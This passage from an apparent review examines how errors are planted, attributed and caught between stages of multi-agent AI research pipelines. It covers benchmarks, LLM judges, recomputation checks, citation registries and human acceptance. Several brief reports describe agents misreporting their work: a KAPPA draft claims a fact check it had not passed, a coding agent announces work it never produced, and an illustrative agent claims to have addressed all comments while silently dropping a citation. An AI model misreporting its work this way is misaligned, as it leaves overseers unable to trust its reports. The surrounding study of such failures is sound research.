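The results for planted errors look much better. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a much larger successor to Who&When, as a set of runs that originally succeeded but failed after one error was planted in each. This gives a firmer causal label than reading a log does. Deng and colleagues tested the same methods and model on 300 text runs from Who&When Pro.

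| Method, with GLM-5.2 | Exact step, natural errors | Exact step, planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole record | 17.9% | 69.7% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 80.3% |

Planted errors therefore appear easier to locate, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. Zhang, Feng and colleagues report that runs average 22.2 steps in Who&When and 7.5 in Who&When Pro, so the planted set has fewer wrong steps to choose from. Near misses also account for part of the difference. The gap for the simple method shrinks from 52 points to 33 if an answer one step away counts as correct. A fair test would plant errors in runs of the same length and on the same tasks as those with natural errors.

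Some real difference between planted and natural errors is still likely, because natural errors cluster at the harder steps. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) notes this clustering and varies the positions of its planted errors to imitate it. *Aegis* (2025) bases its planted errors on the 14 failure modes in the MAST taxonomy, which makes the kinds of error realistic, but an individual error can still be unusually obvious.

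Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, propose five conditions for a planted error to count as evidence:

- It corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
- A simple rule can't find it from traces left by the planting.
- Damaged and undamaged runs are otherwise similar.
- The label doesn't depend on any detection method under test.
- People confirm that it is a real fault.

Neither of the benchmark's own two sets of planted errors met all five criteria. In one set, planting the errors broke a regular pattern in the record, and a rule that checked only for the break found every error. Another part of the benchmark concerns whether agents have more permissions than they need. In one of its six sources, the necessary permission always came first, so a rule that used only the order found all 510 unnecessary permissions without a false alarm.

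A research benchmark could easily have the same flaw. If software adds 30% to a figure in a note, the result may be implausible or contradict a total in the next sentence. Swapping the detection rates from two MASAI analyses would be harder to spot, since both numbers come from real papers. It would also resemble the mistakes agents make when they write up experiments.

### Judges with the same blind spots

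An LLM judge may miss an error for the same reason that the tested model made it. If both tend to read "12% lower" as a finding and overlook "not significant", the judge will approve the faulty claim. Agreement between two judges helps only if they tend to miss different errors. Two judges that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1% if their mistakes were independent, but 10% if they missed the same errors.

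In many evaluations, the model that judges failures may share preferences with the models being tested. RAGChecker used Llama 3 70B as both the checker and one of the tested generators. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol wrote most of the failure labels for robot-controlling agents, one of which ran on GPT-6 Astra, a model from the same family. Zhao, Li and colleagues warn that even agreement between models from different companies can reflect shared preferences.

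In Fine-MFA, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the tested models and also helped judge whether the record supported an explanation. Its own explanations scored 84.9 for support but only 2.9 for matching the reference links. This gap doesn't prove that the judge was biased, because an explanation can be consistent with the record and still describe the wrong path. It does show that scores can differ greatly depending on whether explanations are judged by plausibility or against a reference label.

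Calibrating the judge against human labels, as described earlier, solves the problem only if the calibration set contains errors made by the tested model. Errors made by another model or planted by software could make the judge seem more accurate than it is in use. The human labellers also need to see the original source, because people who see only the judge's explanation may accept the same plausible mistake.

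*A Failure Taxonomy for Source-Grounded Question Answering* reports that Leung and colleagues' automated system agreed with people 57.8% of the time about which stage was at fault in document-based question answering. At that accuracy, an automated diagnosis can suggest where to look first, but it can't reliably rank handoffs.

### What a test of the whole process would record

A test that follows a research question to the final revision would need an identifier for every source, result, claim and commitment, so that it could check a specific link between them at each handoff. In the screening example, S7 might be the paper on interval cancers, N12 the note on it, C9 the sentence in the draft and P2 the promise to label the detection figure.

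| Item passed on | What the record contains | What the test checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Paper, version and passage | Do the notes keep the finding and its qualifiers? |
| Note | Text and source identifier | Does the draft make the same claim and cite the same source? |
| Experimental result | File, run, metric and value | Does the paper attach the number to the same run and metric? |
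| Commitment | Reviewer's comment and promised change | Does the revision contain the change? |
| Claim in a draft | Text and supporting evidence | Is the claim still there and still supported after revision? |

With identifiers, software could look up each link, whereas the number checker had to infer them. But a correct identifier doesn't guarantee that a claim still matches its source, since the draft could cite S7 correctly and still leave out "not significant".

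The test would then calculate a survival rate for each handoff, counting only items that were intact before it. In the 100-claim example, the 20 losses between search and final report might break down as follows.

| Handoff | Intact before | Intact after | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search to notes | 80 | 70 | 87.5% |
| Notes to draft | 70 | 63 | 90.0% |
| Draft to final report | 63 | 60 | 95.2% |

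The note-taking handoff loses the most, so it would be the best place to try a replacement. The test should record deliberate omissions separately from losses. It should also record recoveries, in which a later stage reopens a source and restores a lost qualifier, so that evaluators can distinguish a pipeline that repairs its mistakes from one that makes none.

False alarms can distort the comparison between handoffs. Suppose an auditor catches 90% of broken links and wrongly flags 5% of intact ones. At the first handoff, the auditor flags on average 9 of the 10 broken links and 3.5 intact ones, so the measured loss is 15.6% instead of the true 12.5%. At the last handoff, the auditor flags on average 2.7 of the 3 broken links and 3 intact ones, so the measured loss is 9.0% instead of 4.8%. The last handoff is the safest, but its measured loss is nearly twice its true loss, and more than half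 of its flags are false.

Every run in Who&When and LongRCA failed, so they can show when a method blames the wrong step but not how often it would raise a false alarm about a successful run. CatchBench includes successful runs in some of its tests. One of these tests fixes the share of false alarms at 5% and measures how many real faults a method catches within that limit. Zhao, Li and colleagues add that a poor score can mean either a weak auditor or a record that lacks the necessary evidence. For example, if a pipeline doesn't save its notes, no auditor can tell whether an error began in the notes or in the draft.

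Existing research benchmarks cover parts of this design. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) gives agents 40 tasks from ten scientific fields, along with related papers and raw data, and grades the resulting reports against expert-written criteria. It states that its scoring mainly covers the final report, not the individual research steps. ARC-Bench, the benchmark in *AutoResearchClaw*, scores the experiment stage in one mode and the finished paper in another. Two separate scores can show that good experiments led to a poor paper, but not which result went missing or changed.

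| Benchmark or audit | Handoff it can examine | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchClawBench | None directly | Mostly grades the final report |
| ARC-Bench | None directly | Scores the experiment and the paper separately |
| DRBench Pro | Retrieved material to report | Doesn't separate loss from selection |
| *Into the Unknown* | Experiment to paper | Doesn't follow reviews or revisions |
| *Commitment Checklist* | Reply to revision | Covers human authors and omits the original draft |

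Kong and colleagues list faithfulness across the boundaries between research phases as an open problem. A test of the whole process seems feasible, since researchers have already examined each handoff in the last three rows on its own. Multiplying the published rates would not give the result of such a test, because they come from different systems, tasks and definitions of success.

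## Do checks between stages work, and what do they cost?

A boundary check needs something reliable to compare an artifact with, and some stage has to fix the errors the check finds. The checks in the financial-report pipeline could use the correct answers, but a research system usually has only its sources and its own files for comparison.

A check also needs to be enforced. *VReAct* (2026), a design for agent software, requires a controller to enforce the verification verdict, so that the agent can't proceed past a rejection. Without this, the next agent may ignore the verdict.

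### Errors stopped on the way to a paper

*SCIENTIST CREW* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes ScientistCrew, a system of 30 agents that writes a paper from a folder of finished research. Each agent hands over a file in a fixed format, and software checks the file before the next stage starts. If the file fails the check, the agent that wrote it is told why and gets up to two rounds to fix it.

Software does every check that needs no judgement. For each number the paper may print, one agent writes a short program that recomputes it from the raw results, and the system reruns that program whenever a writer edits the paper. Any quotation from a cited paper must appear in the abstract that the software downloaded. Two auditing agents do the checks that need judgement. One compares each citing sentence with the cited paper's abstract, and the other compares each claim with a ledger of claims that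 the data support.

In five runs, the checks stopped 85 errors, and the responsible agent fixed each one in the same stage. Only some of the 85 would have misled a reader, because the largest group were page layout errors and others were incomplete forms or paragraphs crowded with numbers. The count also includes a separate entry each time a check failed, so an error that took two attempts to fix could count twice.

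Three of the checks raised 8 false alarms between them. One treated "not significant" as a claim of significance, and another rejected exact quotations because extracting the text from a PDF had broken up the words. If these 8 are separate from the 85, about 9% of the failed checks were false alarms. The final check also flagged nine references after an agent corrected only their typesetting. The 8 don't appear to include these.

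### Planted errors and the errors people found

To test the two auditors, Nguyen and Bagci planted five wrong citations and six exaggerated claims in a finished paper and ran the audit three times. The auditors found all 11 errors every time. They raised no false alarms about correct citations, and 2 of their 57 judgements of acceptable claims were false alarms.

Eleven errors in one paper are too few to establish a detection rate. An auditor that catches 55% of wrong citations would still catch all five about one time in twenty. Some of the planted claims were also easy to spot. One contradicted itself by calling two changes "significant improvements" and stating in the same sentence that both intervals included zero.

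Two people then checked five finished papers by hand, two from ScientistCrew and three from a single agent without the checks. They found one wrong number out of 618, in a single-agent paper. The most common error was claiming more than the study had tested, which they found in five sentences. For example, one ScientistCrew paper stated that wrong training labels can reduce the accuracy of "a linear classifier", although the study had tested only one kind, logistic regression.

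On the two tasks that both systems wrote up, each averaged 1.5 errors per paper, but ScientistCrew used about 90 times as many output tokens. Its four-page paper took 93 agent sessions and 130 minutes. Four papers are too few to conclude that the checks make no difference. The studies were also small, and the single agent got only 1 of 299 numbers wrong, so the number checks had few errors to prevent. In the benchmark, by contrast, most papers misreported their own experiments.

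The claim auditor had accepted the sentence about linear classifiers because it matched the sentence to a narrower, supported claim about logistic regression in the ledger. When the same auditor read the finished paper without the ledger, it flagged the sentence. Nguyen and Bagci therefore changed the ledger to list what the study had not tested.

| Check run on the five papers | Overreaching sentences caught, out of 5 | Acceptable sentences flagged, out of 173 |
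|---|---|---|
| Original claim auditor | 3 | 24 |
| Auditor that lists untested cases | 4 | 21 |
| Software search for the listed terms | 2 | 12 |

The researchers wrote the new rules after seeing the five sentences, so the improvement may not carry over to new papers. The original auditor caught every planted exaggeration but only three of the five natural ones. It also flagged 14% of acceptable sentences in this test, compared with 4% in the planted test. The planted test therefore probably overstated how well the auditor works in use.

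### Reports that depart from their records

A system can check its output against its own records without an outside answer key. KAPPA (She and Wang, 2026) translates proofs in statistics papers into Lean, a language in which software can verify every step. A coordinating agent then drafts a report for each paper's authors from the recorded verdicts and reviews. Before the report is delivered, another agent running on a stronger model compares every statement in it with those records.

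This fact check found 9 to 25 problems in each of the 14 first drafts, with an average of 16. Twelve drafts had at least one major problem, typically a statement that the records did not support. One draft included advice to the authors to add an argument that no reviewer had asked for. Others included wrong line numbers or a statement that the report had passed the fact check, although it had not yet been corrected. Most of these problems look like handoff failures, because the coordinator had access to the records.

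The 224 problems are strong evidence that the report-writing stage needs a check, but weaker evidence of how well this fact check works, because She and Wang don't report how many problems it missed or how many of its objections were mistaken. They also don't give its cost separately. A full first check of a paper cost $10–65 and took one to three hours.

Blocking checks can also stop good work. In a run of an earlier version of KAPPA, the checking agent found a translated statement faithful to the paper, but the permission system denied the command the agent wrote to compile it. The agent failed the statement twice for lack of evidence, work on a result that depended on it never started, and the run ended with two of its three results unfinished.

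Comparing a text with its evidence can reveal false statements more easily than omissions. Zhuang, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *From Trajectories to Evidence*, built a separate check for omissions into research agents at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. One agent receives a stage's input and the next stage's requirements, but not the artifact the stage produced. It lists the information the artifact needs to contain, and software reports anything missing. A second agent checks the artifact against the evidence. The stage has to repair its own artifact, and if the repairs keep failing, the system stops that line of work, returns to an earlier version or asks for help.

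With these checks, the share of proposals accepted rose from 73.3% to 100%. The increase partly reflects repeated revision, because the same checks decide acceptance and the agents could keep revising a proposal until it passed. A later audit traced every sampled passage to its source but found that the accepted material left out 12.6% of the blocks in the source papers' method sections.

For code, completeness rose from 92% to 97% and "observability", presumably whether a run leaves enough to inspect, rose from 67% to 100%. Alignment with the proposal rose only from 50% to 52%, so the checks hardly affected whether the code did what the proposal described. The writer and both checkers ran on the same model, which may have misread some proposals in the same way each time.

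### What a fixed reference list can guarantee

A citation registry is a list, maintained by software, of the sources a pipeline has retrieved. The model cites an entry in the list, and the software prints the reference from that entry. An invented paper can't appear in the references because it has no entry, and a paper cited in two sections can't appear twice under different numbers because it has only one.

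The model still selects which entry to attach to each sentence. If the registry for the screening report contains both the interim MASAI paper and the one on interval cancers, the drafting stage can cite the interim paper for the 12% figure. The bibliographic details would all be correct, but the cited paper would not support the claim.

Sadeghi and Khajavi report results in *Lab Notes* that fit this reasoning. They built CiteVerify, which checks whether each cited work exists and then whether it supports the claim, and used it on two versions of a system that writes physics reports. The model wrote its own reference list in one version, and a registry supplied the list in the other.

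| 46 physics reports | Model's own list | Registry |
|---|---|---|
| References with a fault | 12 of 725 (1.7%) | 2 of 907 (0.2%) |
| Entirely fabricated references | 2 | 0 |
| Claims that the cited source contradicts | 65 of 3,293 (2.0%) | 86 of 4,611 (1.9%) |

The registry version had far fewer faulty references, but the rate of contradicted claims barely changed. That rate also excludes less severe support failures, such as sources that are relevant but insufficient, which CiteVerify classifies separately. Each version ran only once, and they retrieved sources differently, so the registry may not account for the whole improvement.

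When CiteVerify can't confirm that a reference exists, it removes the citation before checking whether the remaining citations support their claims. If a claim is unsupported, it can search for a better source, which carries the same risk as adding citations after writing.

### Checks that can only advise

*Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) added coordination to three existing research systems in steps. First the agents could exchange messages, then the current agent could choose which agent worked next, and finally each agent received a contract and a verifier checked its work. The contract states the objective, the files the agent may use and the output it must produce. The table gives mean scores out of 100 on tasks from ResearchClawBench, with the estimated cost per task in brackets.

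| | Agent Laboratory (10 tasks) | EvoScientist (10 tasks) | ARK (5 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 5.47 ($7.09) | 15.99 ($15.44) | 16.66 ($69.31) |
| With messages | 9.63 ($4.89) | 12.07 ($24.67) | 17.40 ($88.88) |
| With choice of next agent | 12.08 ($4.33) | 18.53 ($50.40) | 18.42 ($64.42) |
| With contracts and verification | 9.88 ($4.48) | 15.96 ($51.50) | 17.98 ($96.69) |

Adding contracts and verification lowered the mean score in all three systems compared with the previous step, and raised ARK's cost by half. The verifier compared the saved files with the contract and passed its verdict to the next agent, but it couldn't return the work, stop the run or choose who fixed the problem, so it would not meet *VReAct*'s requirement that the verdict be binding.

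The lower scores are weak evidence that verification does harm. Each result comes from a single run, all with the same random seed, and one physics task accounts for almost all of the drop in two systems. On that task, Agent Laboratory fell from 24.55 to 4.30 and EvoScientist from 43.10 to 16.45. On the other nine tasks, the average score hardly changed for either Agent Laboratory (10.7 to 10.5) or EvoScientist (15.8 to 15.9). Across all 25 pairs of runs, the score rose in 11 and fell in 14. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the contracts from that of the verifier.

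A smaller test on another benchmark, DiscoveryBench, had the opposite result. The version with contracts and verification gained 25.9 points over the original systems, compared with 18.1 for the version without them. That gain came mostly from two of the six comparisons, so the evidence for it is no stronger than the evidence for the losses.

In EvoScientist's run on the physics task, the reviewer found a mistake that the system never fixed. The report gave a standard error of 0.011 where the data gave 0.015. A planning agent proposed changes to the code, but the system then called the planner again at every remaining step until the run reached its limit, and no scientific file changed. In the version without contracts, the reviewer noticed that the report was almost empty, and the next agent wrote it. The reviewer was part of EvoScientist in both runs, so the difference between them may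 have nothing to do with the added verifier.

A contract can also require too little. In another EvoScientist run, the plan for a geometry-proving program had six parts, including a neural network and a search method. The agents built only the foundation, which solved none of the 30 test problems, then analysed it and wrote it up. All seven verdicts were "supported", because the checks on the code required only changed files and some output. That simple test still helped in a different run, where it caught a coding agent that had announced its work without producing any, and the next agent supplied the missing program.

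### A corrected number beside an obsolete claim

In ARK's run on the physics task, the agents compared two ways of estimating the fidelity of quantum circuits of different depths. The reviewer found that the paper gave 0.557 at depth 10, while the results file had 0.4502. The agents corrected the value to 0.450, and one later checked the corrected figures against the individual results.

The final paper still states that the two methods differ most at depth 12, where the gap is 0.019. Later in the same paragraph, it gives the largest gap as 0.068, at depth 10, which matches the table. A check that only searched for the corrected number would find it in the right place and pass the paper, even though the obsolete sentence is still there.

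Checks in this run worked well on individual values. When one agent added a panel to a figure, another noticed that the program had divided by 20 measurements per circuit instead of 100, and corrected the interval. But the agents failed to trace what else depended on a corrected result. Liu and colleagues note that this run had an expanded budget, so it is useful as an example of repair but not for comparing scores under equal budgets.

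KAPPA traces such dependencies by storing a digital fingerprint of each approved statement and a list of the results that use it. If a revision changes the statement, the system checks those results again. For three published papers, a second check after revision cost 23–86% as much as the first, depending on how much had changed. The tracing works because a mathematical proof refers explicitly to the lemmas it uses. In an ordinary paper, somebody would have to record that a sentence about the largest gap depends on every value in the table.

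### A person who accepts each revision

*TRACE* (Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite, 2026) proposes that a person decide whether AI work may enter a research project. For each unit of work, a record lists the instruction, the choices the agent made and the checks it ran. A researcher then accepts, returns or refuses the work. Neither silence nor the agent's statement that it has finished counts as acceptance.

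The invented example used to illustrate TRACE resembles the revision failures described earlier. A coauthor asks for a clearer explanation in the theory section. The agent adds one and reports that it has addressed every comment, but it also drops a citation and reorders two hypotheses. Under TRACE, the revision stays out of the manuscript until the coauthor has seen those changes. This addresses a gap left by the automated remedies for revision damage, which protected content but made citation support worse.

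TRACE also keeps each correction open until someone has rechecked it in every affected output. In the physics paper, the correction to the value at depth 10 would have stayed open while the sentence about the largest gap was unchecked. The rule works only if someone recognises that the correction affects that sentence.

The checks take attention, and Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite acknowledge that following the rules by hand can be "cognitively taxing". Suppose a revision has 12 changes, about the average number promised to reviewers per ICLR paper. If comparing each change with the old draft and its source takes five minutes, checking each round of revision takes an hour of a researcher's time. Approving the changes without reading them would save that hour, but the check would no longer protect against errors.

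Some of this is deliberate, since the proposal aims to limit the pace of AI work to what people can follow. The accompanying software reduces the effort by having agents keep the records and by listing the decisions a person still has to make. A researcher may also authorise an agent to accept work within stated limits while remaining accountable for it. That saves more time, but the decision then depends on an automated check again. Nobody has measured whether teams that use TRACE produce better research, but the authors plan a pilot study.

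More human checkpoints are not necessarily better. *AutoResearchClaw* compared seven levels of human involvement in automated research. The acceptance rate was 25% with no human involvement, 50% with oversight at every step and 87.5% when a person stepped in only at important decisions. All three figures are multiples of 12.5%, so there may have been as few as eight papers at each level. In that case, the difference between 50% and 87.5% could easily be due to chance.

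### Which check suits which handoff

No study has compared these checks on the same system, so choosing one for a given handoff requires judgement. The best choice depends on what the artifact can be checked against. If the receiving stage can question the sender, asking a clarifying question adds little overhead. Tests of accountable handoffs on exam and coding problems suggest that a consistent format also helps.

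| Handoff | Suitable check | Compare with | Who should fix the error | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search to reference list | Citation registry | Bibliographic record | Software, from the record | A real source attached to the wrong claim |
| Notes to draft | Separate reader for each cited claim | Full text of the source | Drafting stage | A subtle change of meaning that the reader also misses |
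| Plan to code | List of required parts, then a test of the method | Original plan | Coding stage | Complete code that does something else |
| Experiment to paper | Program that recomputes each number | Raw results and the list of untested cases | Writing stage | A correct number with the wrong description |
| Reply to revision | Commitment checklist | The reply and both drafts | Revision stage or author | Vague promises |
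| Revised draft to final report | Recheck of dependent claims, then a person's acceptance | Previous draft and open corrections | Revision stage, after a person returns it | A dependent claim that nobody listed |

Whether a check should block the next stage depends on how often it is wrong. A number that doesn't match when recomputed is a good reason to stop, because false alarms are uncommon and easy to diagnose. The improved claim auditor in ScientistCrew flagged 25 of the sentences that people had labelled, but 21 of those were acceptable. If it could block the paper, writers would have to change 21 sound sentences to fix 4 bad ones. It is better to return its objections to the writer as questions that need an answer, and have a person decide the few that the conclusion depends on.
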